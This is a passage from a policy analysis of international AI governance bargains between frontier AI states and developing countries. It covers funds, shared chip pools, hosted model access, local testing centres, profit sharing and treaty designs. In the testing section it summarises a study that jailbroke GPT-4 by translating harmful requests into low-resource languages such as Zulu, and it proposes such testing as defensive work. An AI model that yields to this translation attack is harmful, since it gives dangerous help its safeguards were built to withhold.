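The second Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York in May. Governments will not vote there, so the most useful evidence of their positions will be whether the poorest countries send people who work on AI, whether anyone has paid into the trust fund that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want, and whether the panel's evidence gets a formal hearing. At the first Dialogue, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and China presented its cheap open models as a public good. Developing countries could again listen to both without committing to either.

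Switzerland hosts the next summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva in June. If most of the New Delhi signatories also signed a Geneva text with a dated promise on safety, such as a deadline for sharing test results, that would be good evidence that broad support does not depend on leaving frontier risk vague. If the text had nothing firm on either safety or money, we would learn very little from a long list of signatures.

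Britain's G20 presidency may be the best test of how these groups position themselves, because India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, South Africa and China will all negotiate the same text. The G20 normally works by consensus, but in Johannesburg in November 2025 the other members adopted a declaration even though the United States stayed away and Argentina refused to endorse it. Britain could also try to adopt its Manchester Compact without full consensus. Most of the developing members would probably sign four general guardrails. India would resist any wording that limited its right to build models, and South Africa would want a commitment on capacity. Barbados and most of the least developed countries will not take part, except through the African Union or as guests. They would have to wait for the UN framework, which Guterres wants governments to finish by November 2027.

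## What could they be offered in return?

The sponsors of frontier safety rules don't control most of what developing countries want from them. Britain and Finland can offer money and trained testers, but only a company can offer its model, and if the model is American, only the US government can promise not to block it.

Benefit sharing means giving states that do not build frontier AI a share in its gains. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) sorts the options into sharing resources such as chips and data, sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing the money AI earns. The three motives it gives are development, technological self-determination, and diplomatic aims such as wider support for AI governance. These motives favour different offers. For example, a free subscription to an American chatbot may help a Kenyan teacher a good deal,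 but it does not make Kenya more technologically independent.

| Offer | Who owns what is offered | Rough cost | Could it spread dangerous capability? | Have governments asked for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants for skills, data and basic computing | Donor states and philanthropies | $1–3 billion to start | Very little | Yes, widely |
| Regional pool of 1,000 chips | The pool's members, after buying under US export rules | $120 million over five years | A little | Yes |
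| Guaranteed or cheaper hosted models | A company, subject to its home state | $60 million a year for a million users at $5 a month | A little, since the supplier can cut off abusers | Yes, India most clearly |
| Testing centre for local languages | The country itself | $3 million a year for a small one | Very little | Yes |
| Jointly built frontier model | The partners | Over $1 billion for one training run | The most, if partners get the weights | Rarely |
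| Share of frontier profits | Shareholders and the states that tax them | Nothing until profits are enormous | None directly | Rarely |

The costs of the hosted models and the testing centre are illustrative.

### The Global Fund

A UN advisory body proposed a global AI fund in September 2024. One of its members, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, warned that without such a fund the world risked repeating its experience with climate change, according to Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024). The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records that governments asked the Secretary-General that month for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the idea into account, but they did not commit to paying for a fund.

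The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out a design for the Fund that sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The Fund would start with the bottom two tiers, which private investors mostly avoid, and give each country a minimum of skills, computing, data and models. With $1 billion to $3 billion, it could move a group of countries up one tier in two to four years, and it would close once it had met its goals. Donors, UN agencies and recipients' representatives would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts would assess its investments.

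In February 2026 Guterres set the Fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). That is true of the very largest companies, such as Amazon or Apple. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the Fund (The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). After the Bridgetown summit in November, allAfrica still described it as a proposal. No one appears to have made a public pledge so far.

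In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a policy organisation that developing-country governments set up and own, asked for the Fund, technology transfer and control over how others mine national data. Some sponsors of the safety agenda now accept the principle that AI's benefits should be shared more evenly. Finland's transport ministry described this as part of the main message from Bridgetown, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

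If the Fund raised the full $3 billion and divided it equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. In the worked example in which members got AI two years late, a country needed about $7.1 billion to make joining worthwhile, or $260 million if AI added little to its economy. Each country's share would be far below either figure, but it could pay for an office that reports incidents and follows standards, at $10 million a year, for three years. That is reasonable compensation for accepting rules that bind frontier developers and delay nothing else.

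Larger sums have been announced elsewhere. An African summit in 2025 resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but the UN Secretary-General warns that several such announcements lack identified funding sources. Even if the fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the recent announcements.

Countries can share training and expertise without a fund. After a joint call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya, governments began nominating national institutions for a UN-supported network that does this. Fourteen had done so by February, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, and more than 20 by July, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). The first fourteen included Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Senegal, so some fairly poor countries are offering help as well as asking for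 it.

### What would 1,000 chips buy?

Xinhua reports that participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. They did not set a size. India already has a national pool, which aims to make more than 38,000 GPUs available as public infrastructure. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports that Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, presented a platform called Maitri for sharing such resources with other countries.

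Suppose a group of countries buys a pool of about 1,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The chips come in racks of 72, so the group would need 14 racks, which hold 1,008 chips. Nvidia does not publish prices, but press reports have put a rack at about $3 million. Each rack draws about 120 kilowatts.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over five years ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 14 racks at $3 million | 42 |
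| Networking, storage and spares | A quarter of the cost of the chips | 10.5 |
| Building, cooling and backup power | 2 megawatts of equipment at $12 million each | 24 |
| Electricity | 2.6 megawatts with cooling, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | 17 |
| Staff, repairs and support | $5 million a year | 25 |
| Total | | About 119 |

If the chips were busy 70 per cent of the time, each hour of use would cost about $3.80. Commercial clouds have charged broadly similar rates for this generation of chips, so a pool would probably not save its members much money. Members would gain control over who uses the chips and could keep running them if a foreign cloud company cut them off. The building would also outlast the first set of chips. But if the site had to run on diesel for much of the day, its power bill could easily double.

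The pool could run almost any open-weight model. Kimi K3 needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory if each of its parameters takes one byte, and a single rack has over 13 terabytes. If each chip produced 300 tokens (word fragments) a second, a cautious guess for a model that large, the pool would produce about 26 billion tokens a day. That is enough for ten million farmers to ask five questions each and get 500-token answers. AI agents use far more tokens. If each agent used five million in a working day, the pool would support about 5,000 of them, too few to automate much of a region's office work.

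The pool would be more limited for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. Each Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times as much work as an H800, so the pool could repeat that run in about seven weeks, not counting the experiments that preceded it. It could adapt existing models to Hausa or Bengali far more quickly, but it could not train a frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, nine times the five-year cost of the whole pool. It also estimates that American AI computing capacity was 1,079,000 H100 equivalents, a common unit of computing power, in October 2025, compared with about 2,500 for the pool.

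Such a pool would spread little dangerous capability, because anyone with a credit card can already rent similar chips. Its operator should still know who is using it, since someone could use it to strip the safeguards from an open model or search for software flaws. Chips are also much easier to track than model weights, because they stay in one building and inspectors can count them.

There is a good argument against buying a pool. The Center for Global Development thinks indebted governments would do better to create conditions in which businesses adopt AI productively. That is probably right for a country where most firms lack electricity and skilled workers. A pool makes more sense for universities, hospitals and language projects that already have trained people but can't afford commercial rates. Renting first, and building only if there is demand, would also be cheaper.

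### Access to hosted models

Hosted models are the cheapest way to give people access to near-frontier AI. Companies already discount access when they want a market. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of one of its paid ChatGPT plans. A sponsor government could buy discounted access in bulk for teachers or nurses in poorer countries. At $5 a month, a million subscriptions would cost $60 million a year, and the company's own cost might well be lower.

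Price is easier to settle than supply. A guarantee of supply needs both the company and its home state, and the June 2026 suspension showed that the state can overrule the company within hours. Washington's assurance to India has some value, but an American law overrode even the written contract to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station.

A better guarantee would limit what the supplier's government may do. It could commit that government to giving several months' notice before any general restriction and to acting against named abusers without blocking whole countries. It could also let customers keep using the version they already have while officials investigate a new one. The United States would have to respond more slowly in an emergency, so it would probably insist on an exception for severe dangers, and buyers would then argue over who decides which dangers are severe.

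A stronger version would work like the nuclear fuel bank, with a neutral host holding a copy of a model's weights and continuing to serve approved customers if the supplier stopped. This would create a second site where someone could steal the weights, and few companies would agree to it for their newest models. It is more realistic for a model a year or two old, which might be good enough to keep a hospital system running.

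Hosted access to AI models spreads danger less than downloads do because the supplier can close abusers' accounts, but customers worry about that same control. Abecassis and colleagues list ways a frontier state could exploit it, including copying sensitive data and withholding the best capabilities. No guarantee can remove the supplier's control entirely without also removing the safety advantage.

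### Testing in local languages

A government that owned a testing centre would not need a supplier's permission to use it. A small centre might have 25 staff and cost $3 million a year, including model use. Fifty such centres would cost $600 million over four years, a fifth of the Global Fund's target. Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year, but it studies frontier dangers that a small centre would not try to cover.

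Its staff would write test questions in the country's languages, give them to a model, and have local doctors, farmers or lawyers judge the answers. They could do this with an ordinary customer account. They would quickly catch a translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

The sponsors would benefit too. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4. When an attacker could try several such languages, the model gave harmful help with 79 per cent of the requests, against less than 1 per cent in English. Developers have presumably improved their safeguards since then, but the same method could test any new model. A Zulu-speaking tester can find a flaw in an American company's safeguards that endangers Americans as well, so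 this offer helps both sides more directly than most of the others.

Outside testing has limits. The Next Web reports the UN panel's warning that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, and that the companies still run many of the safety assessments themselves. A small centre could not examine a model's weights or test it before release without the company's agreement, and a poor result would have little effect if the company ignored it. Centres would have more influence if larger markets accepted their findings. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that participants in a February discussion thought mutual recognition was essential to reducing the burden of compliance on developing countries.

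### Building a model together

Abecassis, Barry and their co-authors propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with strong research, build a frontier model together. They argue that a country relying on imported or open models could lose access to new ones. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it, so ten countries can split that cost.

The plan looks more feasible for Europe than for most of the G77. It relies on European supercomputers and planned sites with over 100,000 AI chips each, and the leading computing cluster may cost $20.6 billion by 2028. One of the plan's 29 authors is a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. India or the United Arab Emirates could contribute engineers or money, but Zambia could join only on concessional terms.

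Two of the plan's arguments are weaker than they look. The first is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, but that count includes people who left for California long ago and may not want to return. The second is that the partnership would escape export controls, but it would depend on American chip technology and so still be subject to them.

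It also carries the greatest safety risk of the six offers. A third contender could speed up the race, and the weights could leak from any partner that held them. The partners could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the weights at one secure site and guaranteeing each member access. That would be much closer to a shared hosted service than to technology transfer.

Southern civil-society groups call for public computing on a global scale and for common but differentiated responsibilities in AI cooperation in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, 2026). CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy, describes their proposal as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. A central hub would coordinate research centres and open their computing to people from developing countries, but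 it would not need to train a frontier model.

### A share of the profits

If frontier AI became extremely profitable, most of the money would go to a few companies' shareholders and the governments that tax them. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, 2020) proposed that companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. In its example, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent.

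With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that earned $200 billion in a year would pay 1 per cent of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $0.8 billion. A company that earned $2 trillion would pay about $171 billion. The clause would therefore give developing countries almost nothing at today's profits, but a great deal if AI transformed the economy and one company captured much of the gain. Companies can make this promise now at little expense and could easily abandon it later. OpenAI, for example, used to cap its investors' returns, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

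The UN Secretary-General suggests a smaller contribution that could start sooner, in which a group of technology platforms would voluntarily donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Applied to about $6 trillion of online retail sales, this would raise between $0.6 billion and $3 billion a year, enough at the top rate to fill the Global Fund in a year. The report compares the idea with an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and other governments imposed that charge by law, so the closer precedent is the Digital Solidarity Fund, which was also voluntary and raised very little.

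### Chips for Peace and an IAEA for AI

Several proposals combine such benefits with safety duties. In the 2024 Lawfare essay "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies form a group whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and working together to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Export controls on chips are an obvious tool for the third. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the IAEA.

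O'Keefe's plan makes benefits part of the bargain from the start, which the Bletchley sponsors did not do. Its weakness is that the founders would decide what counts as undercutting. Pakistan would probably see the third commitment as gatekeeping. The plan also lacks its intended leader for now, because Washington has refused shared oversight.

The nuclear record suggests sharing ordinary uses freely and guarding the technology closest to a weapon. In AI, that would roughly mean sharing applications, computing for everyday use and older models, while guarding the weights of the most capable models and the means of training them. This separation is harder to maintain with AI because a model that repairs a bank's software can also find flaws in it that attackers could use, whereas a power station can't make bomb material without other plants.

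OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, able to inspect systems and require audits above some threshold of capability or computing. Guterres said soon afterwards that he was favourable to the idea of such an agency. For developing countries, the attraction is that the IAEA delivers help as well as inspections. Two differences matter:

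- The IAEA inspects mostly countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect mainly companies in the United States and China. Most of the G77 would be asking for inspections rather than submitting to them.
- Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium. Someone can copy model weights in hours, so an agency would have to watch chips, training runs and security practices instead.

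The first difference makes an IAEA-like body easier for the G77 to accept but harder for sponsors to justify funding. In 1968, countries were offered technology in return for giving up the bomb. Most developing countries have no frontier AI to give up, so sponsors would mainly get reporting, testing and political support in return for their help.

A more modest package needs no new agency. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposes an annex setting out a common testing framework for frontier AI, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Another proposed annex links regional hubs, shared computing, multilingual data and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. Governments could negotiate the two together, so that neither the safety sponsors nor the G77 got only the annex they wanted, but the Dialogue would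 need a stronger mandate for this.

### Three objections

The most serious objection on safety grounds is that transfers will speed up the race. This is a strong argument against a jointly built frontier model, but the other offers are too small to matter much. If the Fund spent its whole $3 billion on pools like the one above, it would buy about 25, which together would have less than 5 per cent of the AI computing that Abecassis and colleagues count in the United States and China. American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Paying for subscriptions sends money to the leading companies, but $60 million a year would not change how fast they train.

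Dependence is a better objection to most of the offers. A country that trains its civil servants on one company's free model will find it expensive to switch when the price rises, and donated chips are useless once nobody pays engineers to run them. The co-chairs of the July Dialogue saw some agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone" (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Business groups told the same meeting that access to technology is not enough (AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)), though they would profit from the infrastructure they want governments to support. Spending on skills and data that work with any model would reduce this dependence, though the country would still be buying chips.

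The third objection is that these offers go to governments rather than people. A ministry might use shared chips to watch journalists, as the surveillance cases in Uganda and Zimbabwe suggest, or waste them. The UN Secretary-General proposes to release grants as recipients meet agreed targets, on the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Targets work fairly well for malaria nets, which can be counted, but less well for AI, where a government could meet one by training a thousand officials in surveillance software. Under the proposal, the new fund would publish its decisions but report its spending only in total, so a Ugandan journalist could learn that a grant existed but not how the money was spent.

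Donors could do better by funding universities, hospitals and independent testing centres directly, requiring the operator of a shared pool to publish who uses it, and paying part of any profit share as cash to households. Some governments would object to being bypassed, and a donor that wants them to sign a safety agreement will be tempted to give way.

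## Which treaty design would make a bargain hold?

Governments could agree on what each side should give and still not make a deal, because each would be afraid to deliver first. A developing country that passes safety laws first may wait a decade for the promised money, as happened with climate finance, and a donor that pays first may fund an office for reporting AI incidents that never reports any.

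When a bargain involves money, the usual remedy is to trade in small steps. Suppose a country expects $33 million from the Global Fund and spends $10 million a year on an incident office. If the donor pays everything at the start, it risks the whole $33 million. If it reimburses the country only after three years, the country risks the $30 million it has spent. If it pays $2.5 million each quarter after the office files its reports, neither side risks more than $2.5 million.

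Access to AI can't be divided up this way. A hospital either has its hosted model or it doesn't, and a company can't take back weights that have leaked. A treaty needs other protections for both cases.

### Duties that follow capability

The climate regime sorted countries by a list from 1992, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives special status to countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967. An AI treaty could instead base each state's duties on the most capable systems that developers train, store or run on its territory, regardless of the state's income.

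| Tier | What the state hosts | Main duties | Likely members today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Small models, or none | Name a contact for incidents, keep evidence, help foreign investigators | Barbados, Bangladesh, most of the G77 |
| Compute hosts | Large data centres, or developers adapting near-frontier models | Also know who rents large amounts of compute, and protect stored weights | India, Malaysia, the Emirates |
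| Frontier hosts | Developers of frontier models | Also require tests before release, outside evaluation and insurance | United States, China |

China would be a frontier host even though it calls itself a developing country. India would become one if its plans succeed, with the same duties as the United States. That would meet much of India's old complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections only in countries it does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. Indian negotiators might still suspect the other hosts of raising the standard just as India joined.

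The stricter tiers would also gain members over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that an agreement's controls must cover any place with enough capacity to break it. The compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall, so more places will qualify, until a policy reaches an "enforcement breaking point" and stops working. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 800 in seven years. A regional pool of 1,000 chips could then put its owners in the top tier even if they had bought nothing new.

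Companies can also move. Chesterman expects them to look for permissive jurisdictions, so a developer might train in a user state, much as shipowners register in Liberia. A treaty that made both the host state and the company's home state responsible would close most of that loophole.

### Time and money

Rules copied from Europe often depend on regulators that the adopting country doesn't have. Okolo and Raji describe a Kenyan bill that would license robotics and AI but, according to critics, lacks effective enforcement. A Nigerian bill calls for risk assessment but, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not sort risks into levels. A grace period of perhaps five years would give such countries time to write laws they can apply.

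No country should get a grace period for securing dangerous model weights, because a thief needs only one careless host. The ten years that the ozone treaty gave developing countries would be far too long, since the best open models are only months behind the frontier.

The ozone treaty also protected countries that missed their targets because promised help hadn't come. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) asks states only to "collaborate in good-faith" on spreading AI's benefits. It sets no sum or date, so nobody could show that a state had broken the promise. A better clause would list the costs that the fund covers and pause the matching duties when donors fall behind, but never the duty to report an accident in progress.

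### Written grounds for a cut-off

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that foreign customers had no contractual remedy when the US suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026. It recommends that dependent states negotiate standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. Exemptions for allies would leave out much of the G77, but a treaty could give the same protection to any state that keeps its safety duties.

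An appeal could work as follows:

1. The supplier's government sends written notice that names the model, the danger and the users it wants to exclude.
2. In an emergency it may act at once, but the restriction ends after 30 days unless an independent technical panel finds that the evidence meets the published criteria.
3. If the government keeps the restriction against the panel's advice, it pays the excluded customers' costs of switching to another model.

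The third step exists because governments seldom let outsiders overrule them on security. In 2022, World Trade Organization panels rejected the United States' security justification for its steel tariffs, but Washington kept them. It would probably resist both a penalty for ignoring a panel and an order to restore access, though it might accept the penalty more readily.

Customers therefore still need a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably based in different producer countries, plus an open-weight model and the chips to run it. They estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A ministry should store the weights itself, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. In July there were reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese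 open-weight models. A US memorandum of June 2026 directs the country's own national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers, so other governments could fairly ask to be allowed to do the same.

### Who would vote?

The ozone fund gives donors and recipients equal votes. A council for AI could have seven members that host frontier developers or large amounts of compute and seven that mainly use AI. If a decision needed ten votes, including at least four from each group, neither group could impose a rule on the other.

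Votes would matter most for thresholds, which go out of date within months. The ozone treaty's members can tighten existing limits by a vote of this kind, without ratifying a new text, and the change binds even those who voted against it. Few governments would accept that for AI at first. Under a milder rule, a state could opt out within 90 days but would lose access to the fund and the common certificate.

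The council could write the criteria and choose the experts who apply them, but it should not rule on individual models. Its fourteen diplomats could not judge in a few days whether a model helps to make a pathogen, and no company would want to send them the evidence. This arrangement would give Malaysia the say in decisions that it asked for in September, but no veto over a release.

### Who pays for damage abroad?

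Suppose an American company's AI agent empties accounts at a bank in Barbados. To recover the money, the bank would have to identify the model, prove that the company was careless, find a court with jurisdiction and collect from a firm that may own nothing in Barbados. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead.

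Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careless. A treaty could also direct all claims to the developer, so that victims don't have to work out which firm in a long supply chain caused the harm. Tran examines two models for compensating victims. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, even in conflict zones. Since 1957, American nuclear law has combined private insurance with a federal guarantee for larger losses.

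Tran mainly worries that such guarantees would leave taxpayers with the losses while companies kept the profits. A levy on developers would avoid this, but it might not raise enough. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year and paid 0.5% of it, the fund would receive $500 million a year. One attack as costly as the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, roughly $1.7 billion, would use up more than three years of contributions. The fund would still need a cap on each claim or a state guarantee.

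States have occasionally paid each other for accidents. A 1972 convention makes the state that launches a space object liable for damage it causes on the ground. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed, after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing for Chernobyl, and no treaty required it to.

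The Paris Call's clause on cross-border damage is cautious. In the Dutch government's text, it also aims to give AI companies "legal certainty", which often means a limit on what they owe. Liability is even harder to design for open-weight models, because their developers would probably stop publishing them if they had to pay for every crime committed with a modified copy. A treaty could limit their liability to dangers that the required tests should have found.

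### Conditions for entering a market

Macron's proposal at Bridgetown, to make market access depend on accepting the Paris principles, could bind a company whose home government never signs. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes a system in which companies would choose among licensed private regulators to enter a market. Global standards could then spread without agreement between the United States and China. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), companies would benefit from easier access to foreign markets and from not repeating the same checks in each one.

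The EU, India, Brazil and Japan together have more than two billion people, so a company could not easily leave all four markets. If they required a common certificate and Barbados accepted it too, Mottley could attach her condition of sale to it and would not have to bargain alone.

Such a rule could easily become the gatekeeping that Pakistan fears. A start-up in Lagos can't pay for tests designed for OpenAI, so only frontier models should need the certificate. Accredited centres in Nairobi or Delhi should be able to issue certificates that Paris has to accept. Even then, the rule would do little about models that criminals download.

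Some proposals would deny chips to whole states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would deny non-members the chips that could lead to superintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would withhold the most advanced chips from states without safeguards. The threat of a trade ban helped the ozone treaty, but its members had written that treaty together. If only the chip-producing countries decided who qualified, a chip ban would look much more like the American export tiers of 2025.

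### Three packages

The clauses can be combined in many ways. These three packages ask for progressively more, and the chances in the last row are judgements.

| | Incident sharing and joint testing | Tiered convention with a fund | Strict limits with supply assurances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of AI | A stated principle | A legal duty | A legal duty |
| Regulation at home | An incident office, perhaps a regional one | By tier, with outside money for user states | Controls wherever there are large numbers of chips or dangerous weights |
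| Limits on models and chips | None | Tests and security at the frontier | A ban on releasing the most dangerous capabilities, and tracked chips |
| Slowdown | None | Only if members later vote for one | A cap on training for a fixed term |
| Likely supporters | Paris signatories, Kenya, Costa Rica, probably India | Türkiye, Barbados, Pakistan, South Africa, most of the EU | Small exposed states, and the Gulf states as favoured buyers |
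| Likely breaker | A frontier company's home government | Donors | The United States or China |
| First thing to fail | Prompt reporting | The fund's second round of contributions | The supply assurance |
| Chance of agreement by the end of 2029 | Three in five | One in six | One in twenty |

The light package is closest to what governments have already accepted. Sierra Leone, one of the least developed countries, signed the Paris Call in November. Xinhua reported that Guterres asked at Bridgetown for more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. Most of the important incidents would happen in the laboratories of frontier countries' companies, so those countries would deliver first and poor countries would risk very little by joining.

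The treaty would still need money. At $10 million a year each, offices in all 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable would cost $920 million a year, while fifteen shared regional offices would cost $150 million. The treaty should also bar members from using a shared test result to cut off foreign customers without the notice and appeal described above, because governments would otherwise have a reason to hide bad results from their partners. The most likely breach is a home government keeping an embarrassing incident quiet to protect its leading company, and outsiders might not find out for months.

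The convention fits the September speeches best, since it offers Türkiye a binding text, Barbados a role in drafting it and DR Congo a fund. India would probably negotiate hard and then wait to see who else joined. Donors would be the most likely to break the bargain, because their second round of contributions would come after elections and budget cuts, without the publicity of the first. If they then paid too little, duties in user states would pause, and testing would stop first in the countries least able to replace the money.

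The convention's top tier might also have no members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that an agreement adopted by the United States and China would give other states a strong reason to sign. Without those two countries, the frontier duties would reach American and Chinese companies only through conditions on market access.

The strict package would do the most to address the dangers, but it would also place the heaviest demands on developing countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a moratorium that many countries would join, while only a few would take part in the most advanced research. Most developing countries would probably be left out of that research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that enforcement could include making chips shut themselves down. A ministry in Dhaka would then buy hardware that someone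 abroad could disable, so it would need the right of appeal even more than a buyer of hosted models would.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends limiting frontier AI for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. He assumes that NATO members and China would sign and that reputation would be their main reason to comply. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With longer notice, they might not respond in time to an outsider that was catching up.

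A fixed period would also help states that only use AI. Countries without nuclear weapons had leverage until they extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. A limit that needed renewing would let AI-using states keep similar leverage, provided they had votes in the new organisation. But four months is short for a hospital that must replace and retest a model, so suppliers should have to serve existing customers for at least a year after leaving.

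The first real emergency would test the supply assurance. The supplier's government would probably suspend foreign access immediately and argue about the criteria afterwards. Customers would then use the weights they had stored and ask someone outside the agreement for better ones. The United States or China might leave the agreement to compete for those customers.

### Would it be too slow, too weak or empty without Washington?

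Talks among all countries are often slow, and Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. But he also cites the swift action on ozone, where governments went from a general convention in 1985 to binding cuts in 1987. Governments can move even faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later states adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. It took effect that October. The Soviet Union signed it, though it had at first kept quiet about the explosion. The light package resembles that convention, and a draft should be ready before an AI accident makes governments want one.

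Slow ratification is a better objection to putting technical limits in a universal treaty. By the time 150 parliaments had ratified a threshold, it would be based on old models. The treaty should contain the duties and voting rules, and the council should update the thresholds.

Including more countries can weaken the rules if decisions require consensus, as when oil producers kept fossil fuels out of the Antalya text. But small groups aren't necessarily stricter. The 28 states at Bletchley accepted no binding duties, while Türkiye and Barbados have since asked for stronger duties. The main protections are majority voting and tiers that put the strict duties only on countries that host frontier AI development. Abungu and colleagues warn that shutting out the countries where so many of the affected people live would cause resentment in rich countries. A safety rule that loses support there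 may not last.

The American refusal is the hardest objection to answer, and it probably rules out the strict package. A cap on training would not hold while the country with most of the computing power ignored it, and China would have little reason to accept a cap alone.

The light package could work without the United States, though less well. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call without their government, but the Dutch government's list of companies that signed does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Conditions on market access could bring some of them in, unless the United States threatened tariffs in response.

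To survive without the United States, the convention would need rules that let it take effect without US ratification. The ozone treaty took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals it controlled had joined. A two-thirds threshold based on AI compute would let the United States block the treaty by staying out. Negotiators could instead let the duties of users and compute hosts start after about thirty ratifications, and delay the frontier duties until both the United States and China had joined.
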